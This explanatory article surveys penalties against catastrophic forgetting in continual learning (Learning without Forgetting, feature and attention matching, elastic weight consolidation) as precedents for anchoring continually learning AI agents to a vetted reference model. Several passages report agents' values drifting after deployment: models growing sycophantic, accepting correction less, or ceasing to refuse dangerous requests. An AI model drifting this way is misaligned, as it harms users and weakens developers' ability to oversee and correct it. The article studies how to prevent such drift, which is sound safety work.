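# Penalties against forgetting in continual learning, as precedents for anchoring AI agents to a reference model

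## Forgetting in neural networks and the idea of a reference model

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a neural network trains on something new. It is the main obstacle in continual learning, where one model trains on a sequence of tasks without free access to the data from earlier ones. Some remedies keep a frozen copy of the earlier model and penalize the updated model for departing from it. The same method is now a candidate for keeping an AI agent's values stable as it continues to learn after release.

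A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. A language model takes text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual loss for a language model as the average of −log P over the tokens in the data, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each training step calculates small changes to the parameters that would lower the loss, then applies them. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific dataset, starting from the parameters that earlier training produced.

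A neural network stores what it has learned only in its parameters. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a summary of the training data, which the network no longer needs once training ends. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that encode the old behaviour, but the fine-tuning loss contains no term for that behaviour. A change that slightly improves a new answer therefore lowers the loss even if it ruins an old one.

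### The 1989 demonstration

Early researchers expected new training to disturb a network's old knowledge only mildly. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Three years later the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed otherwise. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums containing a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums containing a two.

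French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within one to five learning trials on the twos, the network's correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials they were at 1%, and by 15 trials the network could produce none of its old answers. At first it failed even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both training sets. McCloskey and Cohen changed the size of the network and the learning rate and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes eliminated the forgetting.

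In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"). When they then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, their memory of the first list faded gradually. French attributes the network's much steeper loss to its single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalize from examples to new cases, so a designer cannot simply remove the cause.

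Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the training data interleave them, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Parameters that serve both tasks exist, but training on one task after the other fails to reach them. This is the best reason to think that a penalty might work, since it only has to steer the network towards a solution that already exists.

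Whether an answer counts as forgotten also depends on the measure. The early studies counted an answer as lost if any output unit missed its old target by more than 0.5. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very quickly, although later work found deeper forgetting. Quick relearning is only limited reassurance where safety is at stake, because a model that has stopped refusing a dangerous request will give the user the answer, even if a developer could easily restore the refusal afterwards.

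### Retention against learning

It is hard to train a network on new behaviour while keeping the old, because measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. At one extreme, a developer can prevent forgetting completely by never updating the network, but then it learns nothing new.

A network with a single parameter w illustrates the trade-off. Suppose w = 1 is best for the old task and w = 3 for the new one, with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Training on the new task alone moves w to 3. If the developer adds a penalty λ(w − 1)², where λ is the penalty strength, the total loss is lowest at w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 2 when λ is 1 and 1.2 when λ is 9. In this example, changing λ can only lower one task's loss by raising the other's. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, and the interleaving result suggests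 that a well-targeted penalty can avoid some of this trade-off.

How much better a method performs has to be measured by experiment, and an average score can hide the answer. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network with 0% accuracy on the old task and 100% on the new one. Its average is the same as that of a rigid network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting" therefore means little unless we also know what the network learned in the meantime. Sodhani and colleagues add that a network can fail at both, losing the old task without mastering the new one.

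### Measuring the departure from an earlier model

The frozen earlier copy is the reference model. Penalties against forgetting share one form:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × departure from the reference model

What differs is the measure of departure. For output probabilities the usual choice is KL divergence, which expresses in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q it is

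D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two are equal.

Take a harmful request with two possible outcomes, refusal and compliance. The reference model refuses with probability 0.99, and the updated model with probability 0.50. Then

D(reference‖updated) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.50) ≈ 0.64 nats

D(updated‖reference) = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

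Both lines compare the same two models, yet the second figure is two and a half times the first. Each version weights the comparison by the probabilities of the model written first. D(updated‖reference) becomes large when the updated model often does something that the reference model almost never did, as here with compliance. D(reference‖updated) becomes large when the updated model has nearly stopped doing something that the reference model did often. The direction therefore determines whether a penalty falls more heavily on gaining bad habits or on losing good ones.

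Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* explains the standard names for the two directions of KL divergence for fitting a model to a target distribution. Minimizing the forward divergence, D(target‖model), is "mode-covering" because the model has to spread its probability over everything the target contains. Minimizing the reverse divergence, D(model‖target), is "mode-seeking" because the model can concentrate on some of the target's outputs and neglect the rest. Reinforcement learning trains a language model on rewards for its own outputs, and it commonly includes a KL penalty towards a reference model.

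Distillation trains one model to reproduce another model's output probabilities. An output penalty uses distillation to limit forgetting, by adding a loss term that grows as the updated model's outputs move away from the reference model's on chosen inputs. Learning without Forgetting, an influential method of this kind, uses the new task's inputs. A weight penalty grows as the model's parameters move away from the reference model's, and it usually penalizes changes more heavily in the parameters that matter most to the old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation measures this importance by Fisher information, which is how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in each parameter. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old inputs into the new training, so it needs no reference model.

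These methods require different information about the old tasks. Replay needs old inputs and their correct answers. An output penalty needs only inputs, because the reference model supplies the answers. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore treat it as a close relative of replay. They warn that the inputs should be representative of the old tasks, and that how best to choose them is still largely an open question. A weight penalty needs no old inputs during the new training, but it depends on an estimate of each parameter's importance. Van de Ven and colleagues consider this estimate very hard to get right because the relation between a deep network's parameters and its behaviour is so complex.

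### Agents that go on learning after release

Developers usually test a model, release it and leave its weights unchanged until the next version. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that this practice wastes information wherever a deployed system still receives a usable reward signal. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on users' reactions to its suggestions, in cycles of one and a half to two hours. This training led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Another example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers to riders has updated itself from live results since 2021 and brings in over $30 million of extra revenue a year. Lyft's team conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive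 live experiments before the global rollout.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed, thoroughly tested system is safer. They argue that as the world changes, a fixed system either degrades or needs people to retrain it, and that both carry risks. This is a fair point about the drawbacks of freezing a model, but it does not show that safety test results still hold after an update. If updates came at Cursor's pace, a day-long evaluation would finish when the model it tested was about a dozen versions old.

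Forgetting matters little in code completion, but it matters more when an agent acts on someone's behalf across many kinds of work and its developers have checked before release that it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth and accepts correction or shutdown. They want the agent to keep those values whatever it learns next, and even innocuous training can disturb them. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, then measured refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, acceptance of correction and similar traits. Across 60 combinations of model and measure, scores moved by about five percentage points on average, and individual changes ranged from 26 points worse to 18 points better.

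An agent that learns continuously may drift less noticeably than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes "alignment drift" that unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real experience may vary much more or much less than simulated experience. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss this drift entirely, and would be more likely to detect it by comparing each version with a fixed early one.

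Reference anchoring builds that comparison into training by using a penalty or a limit to keep a model that is still learning close to a vetted reference model. Elcock and colleagues tried a KL penalty towards the original model on two of their four models. Mean drift fell from 4.68 percentage points with no penalty to 2.29 at the strongest setting, and the number of measurements that had clearly shifted fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. The penalty also shrank some of the improvements from fine-tuning, because it penalizes good and bad changes alike. Anchoring can therefore preserve a reference model's faults as well as its strengths, so its value depends heavily on how well the reference model was vetted.

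Their experiment covered single rounds of fine-tuning on one subject at a time, which is very different from an agent updating itself for months. The closest evidence on longer sequences of updates comes from research on forgetting, where the problem has the same structure. An agent's values are stored in the same parameters as its skills, the loss on new experience may include no term for those values, and repeating all the original training after each update would be far too expensive. Continual-learning researchers have also tested these same penalties on many sequences of tasks and measured what the networks retained.

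The analogy has limits. In a typical benchmark, the old task is a fixed set of labelled images, and retention means still classifying those images correctly. An agent's values should also hold in situations nobody specified in advance. Some of the old behaviour should change, too. Chen and colleagues treat continual alignment as a separate stage from continual fine-tuning, one that has to deal with changing preferences as well as safety constraints. A penalty directly constrains either a model's outputs on certain inputs or its parameter values. The empirical question is what this protects, and whether that includes the agent's conduct on inputs nobody thought to choose.

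## Penalizing changes in outputs: Learning without Forgetting

A developer who wants to teach an old network something new often can't use the old training data. The data may be proprietary, nobody may have kept it, or there may be too much of it to run through the network again. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) proposes a method that doesn't need it. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that arrives able to recognize a standard set of objects and then has to learn the ones in its owner's home. The method runs the old network on the new pictures, records its outputs, and penalizes the updated network for departing from them. The old labels usually don't fit the new pictures, but the recorded outputs can still be useful because the penalty is meant to keep the network's responses the same, whether or not they are correct.

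### The algorithm

Li and Hoiem divided an image classifier into two parts. Most of the layers are shared between tasks and turn a picture into features, the internal numbers from which the network computes its answer. Each task has its own output layer, which turns the features into a probability for each of that task's labels. Suppose the network has learned to name everyday objects and is now being trained to name bird species.

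1. The developer runs the old network on every bird photograph and records the probability it gives to each old label. This network is the reference model.
2. The developer adds one output unit per bird species, with random starting weights.
3. In a warm-up stage, only the new units train. Everything else stays frozen until they stop improving.
4. All the parameters then train together on the sum of two losses: the error on the bird labels, and λ times the departure from the recorded outputs.

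Without the warm-up, the random output units' large initial errors would disturb the shared layers. The recording step saves computation because the reference model does not have to run again. Each bird photograph also serves both losses, so it passes through the shared layers only once per training step. Li and Hoiem found training slightly slower than plain fine-tuning and faster than joint training, which mixes the old data with the new.

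### The loss and its temperature

For a single picture, let q be the recorded probabilities over the old labels and p the updated network's current probabilities over the same labels. The loss is

−ln(probability of the correct new label) − λ Σ q′ᵢ ln p′ᵢ,

plus a small standard term that discourages large weights. The primes mark softened probabilities:

q′ᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T), and likewise for p′.

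T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and a higher temperature raises the small ones and lowers the large ones. Li and Hoiem used T = 2, which means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. They set λ to 1 in most experiments.

Suppose the reference model gives three old labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their square roots are about 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 1.35, so the softened probabilities are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Softening therefore raises the third label's coefficient in the penalty from 0.01 to 0.07. If training moves the network's outputs to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, these soften to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the penalty is then about 0.12 nats above its minimum.

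The small probabilities deserve this extra weight because they show which labels the reference model treats as similar. A picture of a new bird may resemble several old categories to different degrees, and a penalty that preserved only the top answer would discard that information. The softening comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used it to compress a large network into a small one. They also point out that the gradients from softened targets shrink in proportion to 1/T², so a developer who raises the temperature T also weakens the penalty unless they multiply it by T².

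Minimizing the penalty −Σ q′ᵢ ln p′ᵢ is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence D(q′‖p′), because the two differ by a term that depends only on the frozen reference model. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) writes the loss as a KL divergence, still with T = 2. This divergence, D(reference‖updated), penalizes the updated model more for losing outputs the reference model favored than for adding new ones. For networks that predict quantities rather than labels, *SLE-FNO* (2026) replaces the divergence with the squared difference between the two networks' outputs on the new data.

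### The 2016 experiments

Li and Hoiem started from networks that already performed well on either ImageNet, which has 1,000 object categories and over a million training pictures, or Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. They then added a much smaller task, such as recognizing 200 bird species or a set of indoor scenes, with 5,000 to 6,000 training pictures. Most runs used AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and a few used VGG, a larger and more accurate one. They averaged the results over three runs of each experiment. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of their nine combinations of network and tasks.

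| Network and tasks | Old task before | Old task after fine-tuning | Old task after Learning without Forgetting | New task, fine-tuning | New task, Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ImageNet → birds | 68.8 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| VGG, ImageNet → indoor scenes | 68.7 | 62.7 | 66.8 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → birds | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| AlexNet, Places365 → birds | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 34.8 |
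| AlexNet, Places365 → indoor scenes | 51.7 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

Fine-tuning VGG on birds lowered its accuracy on the old task by 18.1 points, while Learning without Forgetting lowered it by 8.2. In eight of the nine combinations, the penalty prevented between 53% and 72% of the drop. The exception was handwritten digits, where it prevented only 2.8 points of a 10.1-point drop. Li and Hoiem had expected this, since a network processing a picture of a digit uses little of what it learned about objects such as dogs and teapots.

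Joint training showed that the remaining forgetting was avoidable. After joint training on ImageNet and the birds, VGG scored 68.6% on ImageNet and 75.0% on the birds, both higher than with Learning without Forgetting. Joint training on ImageNet and the digits barely lowered AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet.

With the penalty, new-task accuracy was higher than with fine-tuning on five of the nine combinations, though never by more than 1.7 points. Li and Hoiem had not expected this, and suggest that preserving the old outputs helps prevent overfitting to a small new dataset. They chose how long to train based only on new-task accuracy, so the results favour learning the new task over retaining the old ones.

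The apparent benefit depends a good deal on the baseline. Li and Hoiem gave fine-tuning the same warm-up as their own method. Fine-tuning AlexNet on birds cut its ImageNet accuracy to 50.9% with the warm-up and 42.5% without it. Learning without Forgetting was much less sensitive, at 54.7% with the warm-up and 53.5% without it. The penalty therefore saved about 4 points when both methods used the warm-up and 11 when neither did.

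"Learning without Forgetting" also tested adding tasks one after another, by splitting a new dataset into three groups of categories. Before each round, the method recorded new outputs from the latest network, so the reference changed as the model did. Old-task accuracy declined more slowly than with fine-tuning, but after several additions it fell below that of joint training.

Furlanello and colleagues independently developed a nearly identical method but, unlike Li and Hoiem, concluded that a developer has to keep the old data. They had started with small datasets and added large ones. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to this choice of tasks, and argue that a well-trained network learning a modest addition is the more practical case. That is fair for their household robot, but less clearly so for an agent that learns for months, because its new experience may eventually outweigh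 the training that shaped the behaviour its developers vetted.

One experiment in the paper involves a system that learns while in use. MD-Net, a video tracker, retrains part of its network as it follows an object from frame to frame. Li and Hoiem added their penalty to these updates, with the original pretrained network as a fixed reference. The tracker's score on a standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.383, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The test measured tracking, not retention, so the result is little evidence about forgetting.

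### Outputs, weights and simpler alternatives

A more obvious way to keep a network close to its original state is to penalize changes in its parameters. Li and Hoiem tested this with a plain squared penalty, ½λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ holds the original values of the shared parameters. They tried four or five penalty strengths on each of two pairs of tasks. The results fell between those of fine-tuning and freezing the shared layers, and the output penalty gave a better combination of accuracy on the old and new tasks. Their explanation is that many small parameter changes can add up to a large change in the outputs.

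A toy network that outputs w₁w₂x illustrates the problem. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 1, its output is 10x. Changing w₂ to 1.5 moves the parameters by a squared distance of only 0.25 but changes the output to 15x. Swapping the two original values moves the parameters by a squared distance of 162 but leaves the output at 10x. A plain weight penalty would therefore penalize the harmless swap far more than the harmful change. An output penalty would penalize only the harmful change, at least on the inputs where it compares the outputs.

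This comparison used the simplest weight penalty, which treats every parameter alike. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to some parameters more than others, so Li and Hoiem's result doesn't settle whether penalizing changes in outputs is generally better than penalizing changes in weights.

Lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, worked less well than Learning without Forgetting. When AlexNet was fine-tuned on birds with the rate for the shared layers cut to a tenth, it scored 52.2% on ImageNet, only 1.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on birds was 54.9% rather than 57.0%. Learning without Forgetting scored 54.7% on ImageNet and 57.7% on birds. A lower learning rate reduces all change, whereas the penalty acts on the changes that alter the old outputs.

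How the penalty measured changes in the outputs made little difference. Li and Hoiem compared the softened loss with absolute differences, squared differences and ordinary cross-entropy (the same loss at T = 1), and the softened loss did slightly better. Having some penalty to hold the outputs in place seems to matter more than its exact form. The penalty's strength had a greater effect. A larger λ generally favoured the old task, although values that were too large or too small sometimes hurt both tasks.

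### Matching features and attention maps

Two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations, and an output penalty does not detect the difference. Several later methods therefore compare the networks' internal representations. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) classifies penalties by whether they apply to parameters, predictions, or intermediate features.

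Less Forgetting Learning, published the same year as Li and Hoiem's method, penalizes changes in the features of the last hidden layer. Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016), in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that the output layer only draws boundaries between groups of features, so a network will keep its old answers if the boundaries are frozen and the features don't change. Their penalty is half the squared distance between the old and new features, measured on the new pictures. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then on photographs of house numbers. Plain fine-tuning cut its accuracy on handwriting from 99.3% to 59.9%, while Less Forgetting Learning kept it at 97.4%. On house numbers, Less Forgetting Learning reached 83.8%, compared with 87.8% for fine-tuning. A weaker penalty closed nearly all of that gap, but accuracy on handwriting then dropped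 to about 90%.

These two tasks share the same ten labels, so a frozen output layer suits them unusually well. Li and Hoiem also tested the method on their own tasks. In most cases it retained old-task accuracy about as well as Learning without Forgetting, but its new-task accuracy was 0.4 to 2.8 points lower on all nine task combinations. They attributed the lower accuracy to the method's tighter constraint on the shared layers.

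In *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017) tried to preserve only the features that the old task needs. After each task they trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the features into a short code and reconstructs them from it. They trained it so that the old classifier still worked on the reconstructed features, which forced the code to keep whatever the old task relied on. During later training they kept Li and Hoiem's loss and added a penalty on changes in the code. The code had only 100 numbers for most datasets, so the remaining features were free to adapt.

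When networks trained on ImageNet learned a new task, fine-tuning lost an average of 10.3 points of accuracy on the old task across three new tasks, Learning without Forgetting lost 1.9, and the encoder method lost 1.0. Accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same for all three methods. The encoder method's extra penalty helped, but most of its improvement over fine-tuning came from the output penalty it shares with Learning without Forgetting.

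Rannen Triki and colleagues also tracked how the old features changed during training. At first the new task's loss dominates, and the features move quickly away from their original positions. The penalties then grow and pull them part of the way back. This hardly matters for an image classifier, because nobody uses it halfway through training. But if an agent keeps working between updates, stopping an update early could leave it in a worse state than either the start or the end of the update.

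In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduce LDIFS, which penalizes changes in features at several depths of the network. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million pairs. Nobody can list everything such a model knows, so they estimated forgetting indirectly. After fine-tuning on one dataset, they trained simple classifiers on the model's features for other datasets and checked whether these did worse than classifiers trained on the original model's features. Fine-tuning on house numbers lowered the classifiers' scores by 11.1 points on average. A plain weight penalty limited the drop to 2.1 points, and LDIFS limited it to 0.3. LDIFS also did slightly better than the weight penalty on house numbers. It worked much less well when it compared only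 the last layer's features.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on three datasets in a row: house numbers, everyday objects and aerial scenes. The score changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Penalty | House numbers | Six datasets outside the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting (outputs) | −3.8 | −4.2 |
| Plain weight penalty | −4.5 | 0.0 |
| LDIFS (features at several depths) | −0.4 | +0.1 |

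On the six outside datasets, the plain weight penalty did far better than the output penalty, roughly the reverse of Li and Hoiem's ranking. This is probably because Learning without Forgetting compares outputs only for the labels it already has. Features that those labels don't use can change without penalty, whereas a weight penalty mildly discourages changes to every weight. The same pattern appeared in the two other sequences.

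In contrast, *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation with Features, Logits, and Gradients* (2022) found that matching logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities) worked better than matching features in a sequence of five classification tasks. Weighting each feature by its influence on the output improved feature matching considerably. The two findings are compatible if the best target depends on what the developer wants to keep. Outputs are the natural choice for behaviour the developer can list and test, but matching features may better preserve knowledge that nobody listed, which is closer to the case of an agent's values.

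However, a model can retain its features and still change its behaviour. Mukhoti and colleagues' score shows that a newly trained classifier could still extract the right answer from the model. A language model could likewise keep every feature it needs to recognize a dangerous request, yet stop refusing it. A feature penalty used for safety would therefore also need a check on the outputs.

An experiment with attention maps supports this. An attention map shows how strongly each region of a picture influences the score for a given label. In *Learning without Memorizing*, Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018) describe a network that still recognized a dial telephone after learning new categories but based its answer on the wrong part of the picture. The output penalty was 0.09, the same as when the network used the right part. The researchers therefore added a penalty on changes in the attention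 maps.

The test added ten categories at a time from a subset of ImageNet, and the network chose among all the labels it had learned so far. At 60 categories, the two penalties together gave 97.2% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five. The attention penalty alone gave 26.8%. An attention map records what a score responds to, not how high the score is, so the new labels could probably outscore the old ones without changing the maps.

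Other variants change the inputs or the earlier models used for the comparison. Pomponi, Scardapane and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization*, match the features of the second-to-last layer on a small store of old inputs. They argue that features carry more information than outputs, and that matching them leaves the network more freedom than fixing its weights. Qu, Rahmani and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances of Continual Learning in Computer Vision*, describe a method by Douillard and colleagues that constrains both the final output and the intermediate layers. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation and Dynamic Self-Supervised Learning for Continual Learning* (2025) keeps several earlier models and mixes their outputs. Most of this work concerns images. *GeRe* (2025) notes that few studies had tried feature matching in the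 continual learning of language models, and compares it with output matching on replayed text.

### The 2021 defence

By 2021 many researchers regarded Learning without Forgetting as adequate for two tasks but poor for long sequences, and new methods routinely beat it in their authors' comparisons. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, argued that its poor results were largely due to the networks used in those comparisons. They kept the original loss, with T = 2 and λ = 1, dropped the warm-up, and changed the network and the training images.

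Their main test divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, into 20 tasks of five categories each. The network learned the tasks in turn and was then tested on all 20. A standard AlexNet-style network averaged 31.3% accuracy, not far above the 20% that guessing would give. Removing dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, raised the average to 75.5%. A wide residual network, a more modern design with many units per layer, reached 79.4%. Randomly flipping, shifting and recolouring the training pictures raised this to 86.6%, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 1.5 points after the network first learned them. Joint training on all 20 tasks reached 93.2%.

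Oren and Wolf think dropout hurts because it makes the penalty act on a random part of the network at each step, regardless of which weights the old tasks need. They suggest that the altered pictures help by making the inputs of successive tasks more similar. Wider networks improved the results, but deeper ones did not.

With these changes, Learning without Forgetting beat every other continual-learning method tested. On the same 20 tasks, elastic weight consolidation reached 75.2%, and the next-best method, which uses a second network to generate the weights for each task, reached 85.3%. The margins were wider on a harder sequence of 40 tasks, where Learning without Forgetting reached 78.6%, compared with 63.8% for elastic weight consolidation and 67.3% for the best of the other methods.

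Oren and Wolf used different networks for different methods because the rivals performed badly on the wide residual network. They gave each rival the best design they could find for it. This is a reasonable way to compare complete systems, but it cannot isolate the effect of the penalty. The results do show that an output penalty can remain effective over 40 rounds of training, and that a detail as ordinary as dropout can make it look nearly worthless.

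The test conditions were also favourable. Every task came from a single collection of similar pictures, so the new inputs resembled the old ones. The testers also gave the network each picture's task, so it only had to choose among that task's five labels, never between old and new ones. The method's scores on later benchmarks depend heavily on whether the network is given the task. A deployed agent rarely has either advantage, because the kind of work it does may change from month to month and its requests are not marked with the training round they belong to.

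### Leaving some behaviour out of the penalty

A developer who wants to keep most of a model's old behaviour but remove some of it can express this fairly easily with an output penalty, by editing the targets. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) freezes the current model after each task and uses it as the reference for the next, as Li and Hoiem did in their sequences. When the developer deletes a category, the method drops it from all later targets, so the penalty no longer preserves it.

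The edit is incomplete because the original reference model learned from the deleted examples, and the relative probabilities it assigns to the remaining categories still reflect them. A developer who removed one bad habit from an agent's targets would have the same problem, since the reference model's other outputs could still pass on effects of the training that produced the habit.

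## Penalizing changes in weights: elastic weight consolidation

Li and Hoiem's output penalty beat a weight penalty that treated every parameter alike. Elastic weight consolidation, which a DeepMind team introduced the same year, gives each parameter its own penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalties to springs that pull the parameters back to their old values. The springs are stiff for parameters that matter a lot to the old task and slack for the rest. The method relies on large networks having many parameter settings that perform equally well, so a good setting for the new task is likely to lie near the old solution.

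Matching the penalty on each weight to its effect on the old loss can give better results on both tasks than penalizing all weights equally. Suppose two weights start at 0, and the old task's loss rises by ½(10w₁² + 0.1w₂²) as they move. The new task's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero when the weights sum to 2. If the penalty matches the rise in the old loss, training moves w₁ to 0.02 and w₂ to 1.80. The new loss falls from 2 to 0.02, and the old loss rises by 0.16. With an equal penalty on each weight, at the same average strength, both weights move to 0.28. The new loss falls only to 1.03, and the old loss rises by 0.41.

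### The Bayesian derivation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the stiffness of each spring from probability theory, in four steps.

1. Treat training as a search for the most probable parameters θ given the data. If A is the old data and B the new, Bayes' rule gives ln p(θ|A, B) = ln p(B|θ) + ln p(θ|A) − ln p(B). The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on θ. Everything the old data can contribute is in the middle term, p(θ|A), which acts as a prior: a statement of which parameter values were plausible before the new data arrived.
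2. Nobody can calculate this prior exactly for a deep network, so approximate it by a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on the old solution θ*. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the prior becomes a penalty on squared distance from θ*.
3. Use the Fisher information for the Gaussian's precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information equals the loss's second derivative, or how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move. It requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway.
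4. Keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, a trillion of them for a network with a million parameters. The diagonal has one entry per parameter.

The resulting loss is

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

L_B is the loss on the new task alone. The sum runs over all parameters, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θ*ᵢ is its value in the reference model. Fᵢ is the parameter's diagonal Fisher value:

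Fᵢ = average of (∂ ln p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)²,

where the inputs x come from the old data and the outputs y from the reference model's own probabilities. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in the parameter would noticeably alter the model's probabilities. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (2021), a tutorial on the method, explains the same quantity in terms of uncertainty: the variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, so parameters with low values are those the old data left largely undetermined.

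Researchers tune the penalty strength λ by experiment rather than deriving it. A third task adds a second quadratic penalty, which can be kept separate from the first or merged with it. Researchers have since disputed which is right.

### The digit and Atari experiments

The first experiments used pictures of handwritten digits. For each task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose a random shuffle of the pixels and applied it to every picture, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. They trained a network on one shuffle after another without returning to earlier data. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. A penalty that held every weight equally strongly reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly, much as in the two-weight example. With elastic weight consolidation, the network retained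 the first task and learned the second. Earlier methods had coped with at most two shuffles, but with this one the network learned a long sequence with only modest growth in errors.

They also compared the Fisher values of different tasks to see whether the tasks used the same weights. When the shuffle affected only a small square in the middle of the picture, two tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. When it affected nearly the whole picture, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, where the ten labels were the same.

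The second set of experiments was closer to an agent that keeps learning. An agent played ten Atari games in random order, spending long periods on one game and occasionally returning to earlier ones. The games came from a pool of 19, each of which a network could play at human level when trained on it alone. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to a maximum of 1 for human level, so the highest possible total was 10. They averaged the results over ten sets of games with four runs each.

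Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With it, the agent learned several, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have. Besides the penalty, the agent had a module that inferred which game it was playing, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a few parameters specific to each game. Telling the agent which game it was playing helped only modestly. The penalty protected a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it, and it multiplied the Fisher values by 400.

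To find out why the agent fell short of separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise concentrated in weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values measured importance to some degree. The researchers then restricted the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information, but it still lowered the score as much as the noise concentrated in weights with low Fisher values. They concluded that the method is overconfident that certain parameters are unimportant, and that this is probably its chief limitation.

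### From weight changes to output changes

Elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting look like different ideas, but for small changes they penalize nearly the same thing. Let Δ be the change in the parameters. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs is zero when Δ = 0 and can never be negative, so its slope there is also zero. The first term that remains is quadratic, and its curvature is the Fisher matrix:

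D(reference‖updated) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≈ ½ Σ FᵢΔᵢ².

The second approximation drops the off-diagonal entries. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) use this result to derive elastic weight consolidation from a KL penalty, without the Bayesian argument. With two tasks, their loss is exactly the same as that of elastic weight consolidation.

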